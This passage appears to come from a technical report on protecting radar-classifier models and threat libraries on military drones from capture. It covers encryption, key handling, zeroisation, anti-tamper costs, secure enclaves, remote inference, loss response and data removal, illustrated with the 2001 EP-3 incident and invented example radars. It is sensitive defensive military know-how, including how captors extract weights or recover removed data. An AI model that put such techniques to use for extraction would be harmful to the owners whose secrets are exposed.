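Over a long campaign, protections have to work nearly every time to keep the model safe. Estimates that treat each recovered drone as a separate chance to defeat the protection are optimistic, because a captor that finds a weakness in one drone can use it on every later drone of that design.

### Carrying only what the mission needs

The most dependable protection is to leave information off the equipment, since a captor can't recover what isn't there. The EP-3 carried a processor for digital messages between radars, weapons and control centres. It could handle 40 such signals from around the world, of which China was known to use two. It could also process the data links of two American drones and an American missile. The U.S. Navy and NSA team recommended removing those American links, fitting a processor tailored to the mission, and leaving source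 code out of software sent to the field. "Less is best" was already the rule for American special forces who carried intercept equipment on foot.

Suppose an owner can choose between a worldwide model covering 500 emitters and a regional model covering 40 for the same 100 flights. Each flight receives signals from 30 emitters. Each of these emitters has a 0.1% chance of being missing from the worldwide model and a 1% chance of being missing from the regional one.

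| | 500-emitter model | 40-emitter model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one intact copy | 87% | 87% |
| Emitters exposed by a loss | 500 | 40 |
| Average number exposed over the campaign | 434 | 35 |
| Chance that a flight meets an emitter outside the model | 3% | 26% |

The smaller load cuts the average exposure by 92% and adds no weight. The last row shows the drawback. A threat library would report an emitter missing from the load as unknown, but a simple classifier would label it as one of the 40. The owner therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar signals, especially for a small model.

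A regional model also makes gaps harder to interpret, because the planners may have left a radar out on purpose. The choice of 40 emitters does show where the owner meant to fly and what it expected to meet, but this information goes out of date quickly.

The owner should train the regional model on those 40 emitters alone, since blocking the worldwide model's other 460 outputs would leave what it learned about those emitters in the weights. Training separately adds work on the ground, because with 12 regions every update requires training and testing 12 models. A drone also can't move to another region until somebody loads that region's model.

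A captured vehicle can be valuable to an enemy even if it contains nothing classified. After Iran captured an American underwater drone, the US Navy said the drone was defective and unclassified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*. Both points would limit the damage. But GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a weapon programme whose manager saw no need for protection because none of its critical technology was classified. The programme had lost an estimated 30 systems in military operations, and the Pentagon reported that foreign engineers were trying to copy the technology.

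### Encrypting storage and keeping the key apart

Encryption makes the stored model unusable without the key. A 128-bit key, the length used in the EP-3's cipher machines, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer testing a trillion values per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, so a captor will look for the key instead of guessing it.

Many developers of ordinary devices skip even this step. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on protecting models in mobile devices, notes that the models are often stored in readable form. The same is true of some weapons. A Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

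Encrypting a file adds no weight, and decrypting a small model at start-up takes very little time. Most of the effort goes into managing the keys. If the key is on the same drive as the model, whoever captures the drive gets both. It is safer for ground crew to load the key just before take-off into memory that holds data only while powered, and to keep no other copy on the aircraft.

The EP-3 incident shows how people undermine such arrangements. The plane carried nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages that would not be needed until well after the flight. The squadron owned electronic key loaders, which hold many keys and are easy to erase, but the crew had not brought them.

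Each drone should have its own key, so that a key taken from one doesn't open a drive stolen from another. Separate keys are also easier to replace. The Americans replaced the EP-3's other keys in less than 15 hours, but its satellite navigation key took 11 days because it had 250,000 users around the world. Separate keys can't protect the model if every drone carries the same one and a captor already has a readable copy.

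Encryption also fails when someone overlooks a readable copy. The EP-3's portable computers probably held recoverable fragments of files that operators had deleted but not overwritten. A sensor might similarly retain an old version of the model, a log of its scores or a temporary file from an update.

### Holding the readable copy in memory that needs power

When the drone starts, it can decrypt the model into working memory, which loses its contents without power. The drive only ever stores the encrypted file, so that is all a captor finds if a crash cuts the power. Computers already use this kind of memory, so the protection adds almost no weight.

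Keeping the model and its key only in memory that needs constant power makes the sensor less reliable. A brief power failure in flight erases both, and the sensor can't restart without a new key. A small backup battery would solve that problem, but it would also preserve the key after a crash.

This protection is weakest when the drone lands intact. A drone that runs out of fuel or loses its way may come down with its battery connected and its computer running. Some memory also keeps its contents briefly after losing power, so the design should erase it rather than let it fade. Developers must also prevent the operating system from copying working memory to the drive, which many systems do when memory runs short or a program crashes.

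Cutting the power can have unwanted effects. On the EP-3, it wiped the stored frequencies from a satellite radio that the crew still needed. An officer remembered the right frequency, so the crew could contact American commanders after landing. Cutting the power also locked a tape of Chinese naval communications inside its recorder, and the tape was missing when China returned the recorder.

### Zeroisation

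Zeroisation is the rapid erasure of keys or stored data when equipment may be lost. The EP-3's cipher machines did this by repeatedly overwriting the memory that held the key with ones and zeros. The U.S. Navy and NSA team judged the method 100% effective.

Breaking the computers worked much less well. The crew attacked three electronic intelligence laptops with a blunt hatchet and probably destroyed only one of the hard drives. They spent much of their effort smashing displays, while tuners and signal processors survived. The investigators later had people drop, stamp on and strike similar computers in a laboratory, and could not rule out recovering data from any of the three types they tested.

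Erasing a whole disk is thorough but can take too long. The RC-135, a US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, had a command to overwrite its disks in an emergency, but this took about three hours. The EP-3 was on the ground about half an hour after the collision. If the disk holds only encrypted files, the crew needs to erase only the 16-byte key and any readable copy of the files in working memory, which takes a fraction of a second.

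Deciding when to erase is the harder problem. Only one member of the EP-3's crew reported ever taking part in an in-flight emergency destruction drill, and eight had received no training in emergency destruction. A drone has no crew, so its designers have to choose what triggers erasure, such as a hard impact, an unplanned descent or a command from the operator.

Any trigger will sometimes fire by mistake. Suppose 10 of 100 drones come down in enemy territory, and the trigger fires on nine of them and on 2% of the 90 that are flying normally. This protects nine models, but roughly two drones lose their sensor mid-mission. A less sensitive trigger would save those two but might miss more of the crashes.

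Losing contact with the operator is a bad trigger by itself for erasing the model, because the enemy could jam the link and make every drone in range erase its own. It is safer to also require another sign of trouble, such as the drone descending outside its planned route.

An aircraft crew that erases its threat data too early could lose radar warnings on the way home. The EP-3 investigators recommended that emergency procedures list the communications equipment that crews should not erase until they have finished using it. The same rule would suit a threat library or sensor model.

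Zeroisation fails if a crash disconnects the trigger or the power before the erasure finishes. A small separate power supply reduces this risk but adds some weight, and testers need to check that it works after months in storage. The erasure must also cover every copy of the model on board, as well as the logs.

### Anti-tamper protection

A captor may recover equipment that has not erased itself, so designers can add protections against anyone who tries to take it apart. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the directive behind American policy, defines anti-tamper work as engineering to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical information in defence systems. The directive covers exports as well as American equipment. The amount of protection depends on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. By that standard, a worldwide threat model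 on an expendable drone needs strong protection, because the drone is highly exposed and a compromise would do great harm.

Some protections detect tampering, such as a sensor inside the case that triggers erasure of the key when someone opens it. The sensor's circuit needs power even when the drone is in storage, and it stops protecting the model if its battery runs flat. Maintenance or a hard landing may also trigger it and disable a working unit. Other protections physically obstruct tampering, such as an opaque coating that makes it difficult to remove a chip without damaging it.

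The 2004 GAO report gives unusually detailed figures for the cost, though they are more than 20 years old. Two programmes each estimated that anti-tamper protection would add about 10%, or $31 million for one and $56 million for the other. A contractor on a third programme estimated $3,372 per unit, and officials said the work had contributed to a six-month delay. That unit price would add little to the cost of a fighter, but it could exceed the value of a small attack drone.

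Protection can also damage the equipment. On one programme, a coating made the system malfunction, and a national laboratory's attempt to fix the problem melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked. Such problems were more common when engineers added protection after they had designed the rest of the system.

The auditors said that anti-tamper techniques delay exploitation but will not prevent it. The value of a delay depends on how long the secret stays useful. If a captor needs a year to read a regional model that the owner replaces every three months, much of what it learns about the owner's capabilities will be out of date. The same delay gives much less protection to a hidden receiver that the owner hopes to use for another decade.

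Inconsistent protection is another weakness. The 2004 report describes a case where two American services used the same critical technology but only one protected it, so an enemy could have learned about both systems from the unprotected one. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that programme managers still made these decisions largely on their own, without good tools for judging how much protection was enough.

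The 2015 directive is meant to fix this. It makes the Air Force compare anti-tamper plans across the whole department and requires evaluations independent of the programme. It also requires anti-tamper plans to cover key management. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.83* (2020) also requires engineers to manage the risk of reverse engineering, along with cyber and supply-chain risks. An owner of sensor models should compare protection in the same way across every platform that carries a given model, because expensive protection on a fighter achieves little if a cheap drone carries the same weights without it.

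### Processors that isolate the model

Some processors can run a model in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. *TensorShield* (2025) explains that the hardware divides memory into a normal part and a protected part, and that normal software can communicate with the protected part only through a controlled call. This stops someone who has taken over the drone's normal software from reading the weights directly. Of the protections in this section, only this one is meant for a model that is running on equipment an enemy already controls.

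Protected memory is often too small for a large model, so most existing methods split the model and load only some of it at a time, according to *Amulet*. Some designs keep part of the model in normal memory, where it can help an attacker work out the design of the rest. A regional model is smaller and can avoid being split. If the protected area holds 16 megabytes, a 10-megabyte model for 40 emitters fits, while a 60-megabyte worldwide model has to be split.

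Newer hardware eases this limit but slows the model moderately. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tested a recent extension to Arm processors with models for images, voice recognition and chat. Isolating the models added at most 22% overhead. At that rate, a classification that took 5 milliseconds would take about 6.1, which would be fast enough for most sensors.

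The privacy benefit was also moderate. Isolation cut the success rate of a membership inference attack by 8.3%. The benefit was probably limited because isolation hides the model's weights but not its answers, and membership attacks can work from answers alone.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude that isolation makes attacks harder, but that many studies have found ways round it. About half of the defences they reviewed concern theft of the model, so this weakness persists despite attention from researchers. Most of this research is about phones and other commercial devices. A state with a specialist laboratory and several captured drones would be a more capable attacker than most of these defences were designed to resist.

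Very small drones may not have a processor that can isolate a model. One survey in the same review found that heavier protections, such as disguising the model's calculations, need too much computing power for microcontrollers, the simple chips in cheap equipment. Secure boot is still practical on these chips. It makes the chip check that its software comes from an approved source before running it, so a captor can't easily substitute a program that copies out the model. Secure boot does not stop a captor from reading the model directly from an unencrypted drive.

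### Coarse outputs

A sensor can also reveal less in each output. Suppose a drone only needs to ignore, avoid or jam an emitter. If the model outputs one of 40 emitter names, each output can reveal up to 5.3 bits of information. If the protected part of the processor converts the name into one of the three actions and releases only the action, each output reveals at most 1.6 bits. The captor also can't tell from the output whether the drone distinguishes Alder from Birch.

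Withholding the sensor's detailed scores adds no weight and takes almost no time, but a crew then can't see that the sensor was only 55% sure, and other sensors can't combine their evidence with its scores. Engineers have less information when they investigate a mistake. A compromise is to keep detailed scores for test flights and remove that function before the equipment goes to war.

Coarse outputs slow down someone probing the model but cannot stop a prober with unlimited time, and a captor who has the weights can bypass them. They are therefore most useful when the model runs on an isolated processor and the captor can get only its outputs.

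### Running the model on the drone or over a link

The owner could instead keep the model on a ground station or a distant aircraft. The drone would send its measurements over a radio link and receive an identification in return. An enemy that recovered the drone would find no model on it.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines this choice for the much larger models that might one day fly drones. The most capable models need computing power outside the drone, so the drone depends on a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models can run on board but do less. GovAI expects armed forces to use both, and estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years.

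The study also suggests that leading American AI companies may refuse to let their models run locally in combat zones, because an enemy could steal the weights. That objection doesn't apply to models whose weights are already public, but if an owner trains one on secret recordings, the new weights need protection.

A radar classifier is usually small enough to run on a drone, but its owner can instead keep it elsewhere and have the drone send it data. The amount of data depends on how much processing the drone does first. A receiver that takes in a million pulses a second, with five four-byte measurements per pulse, produces 160 megabits a second, which is a heavy load for a wartime radio link. If the drone sorts the pulses by emitter and sends one summary per second for each of 30 emitters, it needs only about 4.8 kilobits a second. Sorting pulses requires no knowledge of particular enemy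 radars, so the sorting software would reveal little if captured.

| | Model on the drone | Model reached over a link |
|---|---|---|
| If the enemy recovers the drone | It may get the model | It gets the radio and the drone's access codes |
| If the enemy jams the link | The sensor still works | The sensor can't identify anything |
| Response time | Almost immediate | Depends on the link |
| Other risk | Each flight adds to the chance of a loss | Transmissions may reveal the drone's position |

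A remote model is most like the cipher machine, because a captured drone contains an access code that the owner can cancel, not the model itself. Until the owner notices the loss, though, the captor could use the drone to send signals to the model and study the answers. The owner should give each drone its own code, limit how many requests it can make, and cancel the code as soon as the drone fails to report.

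The link to the remote model is least acceptable for the most urgent threats. If Cedar locks on to the drone and jamming delays the answer by 20 seconds, the warning may come too late. The owner could put a small model on board for the few radars that require an immediate response and keep the rest in the remote model. With a regional load of 40 emitters, the drone might carry six and a ground station the other 34. Over the 100 flights, the average number of emitters exposed would fall from 35 to about five.

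Those six may include some of the owner's most sensitive knowledge, such as a missile radar's wartime reserve mode. If the owner leaves that mode off its drones, some of them will fail to recognise it when the link is down. This may be acceptable for an expendable drone, but it usually isn't for an aircraft with people on board. Crewed aircraft will therefore probably go on carrying the most sensitive models, and they have the most to gain from the heavier and more expensive protections.

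## Responding when a model or library is lost

When an aircraft fails to return, its owner may not know for weeks whether it broke up at sea or was captured intact, but has to respond anyway.

### The first days

The first step is to cancel keys and access codes, because this takes only hours and costs little. On the day the EP-3 landed on Hainan, NSA staff asked colleagues in Okinawa which keys were on board and told everyone who held those keys to replace them.

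The owner then has to establish which version of the library or model was on board, and the date on the cover may not be enough to identify it. The EP-3 carried two printed editions of its radar parameter list, from March 1999 and September 2000, but someone had updated both by hand through February 2001. The lost aircraft's equipment may also differ from the fleet's standard fit. The EP-3's pilot, Shane Osborn, told The Intercept that other aircraft had recently received a major equipment upgrade, while his was still two weeks away from one.

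If the owner kept an exact copy of a lost sensor model, analysts can run the same tests on it that a captor would run on the original. If the sensor learns in flight, a copy made at take-off lacks what it learned afterward, so the tests show only the minimum that the enemy may have.

The owner should also assume that the enemy will read everything, even if the equipment comes back. Two of the EP-3's computers returned with shattered hard drives. The U.S. Navy and NSA team judged that the crew had not caused this damage and concluded that China had copied the drives and then destroyed them. Elsewhere on the aircraft, some signs of tampering were visible only under a microscope.

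The team started 26 days after the landing and recommended that future teams start within 48 hours. Specialists had advised allowing at least 72 hours for the crew's first interviews, but the crew went home for Easter after 42. Investigators could not question them again for more than 30 days, and by then the crew's accounts had become less accurate. Although a drone has no crew to interview, the people who loaded its files will also forget details.

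Partners need a warning if the lost files contained their data or described their equipment. NSA planned to tell Taiwan what signals information about its forces China had obtained, and to warn partners monitoring Chinese communications to expect changes in them. It set a deadline of 31 July 2001 for most of these messages, four months after the landing. An ally whose aircraft carry the same threat library would need a warning much sooner.

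NSA also decided not to warn several governments whose signals the Americans had been collecting, because doing so would have revealed the collection. The owner of a lost model could face the same problem if the model's classes include a friendly country's radar that the owner recorded without permission.

### Replacing keys and recovering signals

The Americans needed 11 days to replace the EP-3's satellite navigation key, though they had replaced its other keys within 15 hours. US Space Command had never replaced the navigation key worldwide before, and succeeded partly because it had learned to distribute the next edition to users in advance.

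Changed signals can take much longer to recover. China last changed its military call signs and frequencies nationwide in the early 1980s, over a two-year period, and NSA needed several months to pick up its targets again. In 2001, NSA still had not fully worked out how China allocated the call signs, although this no longer affected its reporting. NSA recovered faster from a smaller change between December 2000 and February 2001, which it had almost completely worked out by July.

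Both changes concerned communications. The investigators expected to recover altered radar parameters within a few days, so the contrast with cipher keys is weaker for the knowledge stored in a threat sensor. But analysts can recover a changed radar signal only after the enemy transmits it, while the owner of a key can replace it without waiting for the enemy to act. If the enemy saves a new wartime reserve mode for the first night of a war, nobody can record it before then.

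### What the enemy may do with the knowledge

An enemy that has read a captured library has four main options, and each would look different to the owner's collectors.

| Enemy's choice | What collectors might notice | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Change its signals | Familiar emitters fall silent and unfamiliar ones appear at the same sites | A planned upgrade or an exercise |
| Imitate another emitter | The signal matches one radar, but its location or behaviour fits another | A measurement error, or a new radar of the imitated type |
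| Exploit a gap | Unknown signals, or attacks without a warning | A faulty receiver |
| Do nothing | No change | The enemy never recovered the file |

An enemy who reads the response column of the invented library learns that a signal matching Alder, the long-range search radar, appears on the display but does not trigger the jammer. The operators of Cedar, the missile-guidance radar, might therefore imitate Alder by copying its frequency, pulse width and interval. Alder's scan would be harder to copy because Cedar has to keep its beam on the target. An analyst should therefore be suspicious of an apparent search radar whose beam never leaves the aircraft.

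The EP-3 investigators also worried about deception. One captured directive described how ground stations warned reconnaissance aircraft about Chinese reactions, so China could have transmitted false information to trigger the wrong warnings. NSA thought it had enough monitoring to detect this. The investigators suggested listening covertly while an ordinary reconnaissance aircraft flew nearby, to see whether Chinese forces behaved differently when they knew someone was listening.

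The enemy has reasons to do nothing after reading the library. Suddenly changing its signals would confirm that it had read the library and prompt the owner to start collecting again. If the enemy waits, the owner may keep relying on a library whose gaps the enemy knows.

Routine changes can hide an enemy's reaction to the loss, since many military frequencies and call signs change monthly, quarterly or yearly. The owner can partly allow for this by comparing emitters in the lost file with those that were not in it. Suppose the file covered 40 of an enemy's 100 known emitters, and over the next three months eight of those 40 change their signals, compared with three of the other 60. If all 100 were equally likely to change, at least eight of the 11 changes would fall among the 40 only about 2% of the time. That would be good reason to suspect a reaction, but not proof, since a refit of one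 class of ship could change several emitters at once.

### How the US Air Force updates its threat data

Once the enemy changes its signals, recovery depends on how quickly new data reaches the aircraft. The US Air Force's process has four steps: detect a change, work out its effect, reprogram the equipment, and send the new data to the field. Reprogramming requests are routine, urgent or emergency.

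Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do this work how long each part takes. The estimates below are expert judgements from 2020 and 2021, not measurements. The best case assumes an emergency change for a single radar or jammer.

| Part of the process | Best case | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | An hour or less | 1–4 days | 3 months |
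| Gather intelligence on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the mission data file change | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Load it onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

The experts generally thought that even a high-priority change for one known threat could take weeks or months. A change to the operational flight program, the software that processes the signals, typically took nearly two years. To avoid that wait, programmers sometimes put workarounds in the mission data file, but these workarounds could make later software updates harder.

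The study found several bottlenecks in the update process. Analysts and engineers did much of the work by hand and repeated it for each type of aircraft. Specialists and test computers were scarce. Many aircraft that might detect a new signal could not record or share it, sometimes because the manufacturer controlled the data. Finally, squadrons received a general notice and had to work out whether an update applied to them. Automating individual tasks would mostly shift the delays to other steps. Vedula and colleagues thought basic automation might cut some parts of the process from months to days, but the most advanced threats would require updates within seconds or minutes.

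Emergency updates are faster partly because the intelligence often exists already, for instance from another region. This advantage disappears if an enemy responds to a capture by using a mode that nobody has observed before.

The Air Force has since reported much faster updates. Colonel Josh Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which reprograms the service's electronic warfare systems, said that more than half of the wing's 70 systems met his goal of three hours (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). The three hours probably cover preparing and delivering an update, not finding and analysing the signal, so they don't necessarily contradict the earlier estimates. Koslov also said the wing would need more resources to process wartime volumes of data.

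Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that the wing had also sped up testing and deployment of waveforms. Testing remained a concern in December 2026. Harper's *‘Integration is harder than invention’* (2026) reports that William Bailey, the Air Force's acting acquisition chief, listed keeping tests in step with software updates among his challenges. Bailey also wants machine learning that can quickly characterise unfamiliar emitters, but said he must be able to validate it in a representative environment.

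### How long a stolen library stays useful

Fast updates limit how long an enemy can exploit a gap in a library. Suppose an air-defence force learns from a captured library that its opponent has never recorded three of the force's reserve modes. It uses the first until the opponent's aircraft recognise it, then switches to the second, then the third. The three modes last 180 days if the opponent takes 60 days to turn a first recording into an updated library on its aircraft, but only three days if it takes one day.

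The library's owner can't start updating it until they detect a new mode, so the enemy still gets the benefit of surprise on the first night. Fast updates also help less against a radar that can generate new waveforms in software, because the enemy may never run out of modes, and a library one day behind could always be out of date.

Updating the library, however quickly, does not protect the other secrets in the lost file. The enemy can still learn where the owner's receivers were and which ships the owner could tell apart. It can also learn an allied radar's parameters, which remain useful to the enemy until the ally modifies the radar.

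The owner should usually add new entries without deleting the old ones, because the enemy may switch back. The owner can also widen the ranges in some entries in advance, so that a signal still matches if the enemy changes it slightly. Wider ranges cause more false alarms and may overlap, so analysts have to check that another measurement still separates the emitters.

### Retraining a model instead of editing a row

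Suppose the enemy responds to a capture by moving Cedar from about 4.0 GHz to 3.4 GHz. The library labels the new signal unknown. An analyst can fix this by lowering the bottom of Cedar's frequency range from 3.6 to 3.0 GHz. The range now overlaps with that of Birch, the target-acquisition radar, but Cedar's shorter pulses and steady beam still distinguish it. The rows for Alder and Birch do not change, and testers need to check only for new conflicts with Cedar.

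The three-emitter classifier performs worse because it uses only frequency and pulse interval. With its border at 3.5 GHz, it would recognise only about 31% of Cedar's new signals and report most of the rest as Birch. Retraining on recordings of the new signal moves the border to 3.2 GHz, halfway between Birch at 3.0 and Cedar at 3.4.

| | Cedar signals recognised | Birch signals recognised |
|---|---|---|
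| Before Cedar moves | 99% | 99% |
| After the move, old model | 31% | 99% |
| After the move, retrained model | 84% | 84% |

Retraining restores most of the model's ability to recognise Cedar, but the model now mistakes about one Birch signal in six for Cedar, although Birch did not change. These errors could set off the jammer unnecessarily. Adding pulse width as an input would separate the two radars again, but would require a new model and pulse-width measurements for all three classes.

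A practical network uses more measurements, so the loss might be smaller, but its classes still share weights. Testers therefore have to recheck every emitter after each retraining, and repeat the leakage tests if the new recordings come from a sensitive source. A network may also need hundreds of new recordings under varied conditions, while an analyst may be able to edit a library row after a few good intercepts. Simulated signals can substitute for recordings at first if analysts already know the new parameters.

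In the meantime, the owner could add a short table that the system checks before running the model. If a signal had two-microsecond pulses, a steady beam and a frequency near 3.4 GHz, the system would identify it as Cedar without running the model. Adding the table is as quick as editing a library, but an enemy who captured it could read it just as easily as a library.

### Removing data from a trained model

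After a loss, an owner may want to remove recordings from the model as well as add them. The damage assessment may show that the model contained intercepts from a hidden receiver, or that some recordings came from an enemy deception. The most reliable remedy, as when an ally withdraws its data, is to retrain from scratch without those recordings. Retraining a small sensor model may take only hours of computing, so the owner has little reason to risk a less reliable method unless the model is large or removals are frequent.

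Owners who expect to remove recordings later could, for example, divide 3,000 recordings into 20 groups of 150, train a separate small model on each group, and let the 20 models vote. To remove one recording's influence completely, they would retrain only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining all 20. Ten unwanted recordings scattered across ten groups would mean retraining half the models, so it helps to keep each sensitive source in one group. Like the voting teachers used to protect recordings during training, this method is less accurate on rare radars.

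Other methods adjust a trained model's weights to cancel the effect of the unwanted recordings. One trains the model further to perform worse on those recordings while still training it on the others. This is quick and works even if the model wasn't set up in advance for removing recordings, but there is usually no guarantee that their effect is gone.

By 2025, tests on language models had repeatedly found that material that seemed to have been removed could come back after a little more training, or after developers rounded the weights to save memory. Sensor developers who round the weights should therefore test the rounded version for removed material. No one appears to have published removal tests on a military radar classifier.

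A good test of whether recordings have been removed from a model compares the edited model with models retrained without them. If a membership attack can distinguish the edited model from the retrained ones, traces of the recordings remain. This test requires the retraining that editing was supposed to avoid, but an owner could do it once to validate an editing method and then use that method for later removals. Poor accuracy on the removed recordings is not enough evidence of removal, because unusually poor recognition of one intercept may also reveal that the model once learned it.

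Removing a recording from a model can even expose it if the enemy already holds the earlier version. Suppose the owner removes the Alder signal at 3.2 GHz and 1.55 milliseconds from the three-emitter classifier by reversing one training step. A captor who obtains both versions can subtract their weights and work out the signal from the differences, just as a partner's update can reveal a recording in federated learning. Full retraining makes the comparison harder because it introduces many other small differences.

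None of these methods affects a copy that the enemy has already taken. Removing an ally's recordings protects the ally if another aircraft is lost, but the ally still needs to know what was on the first aircraft.
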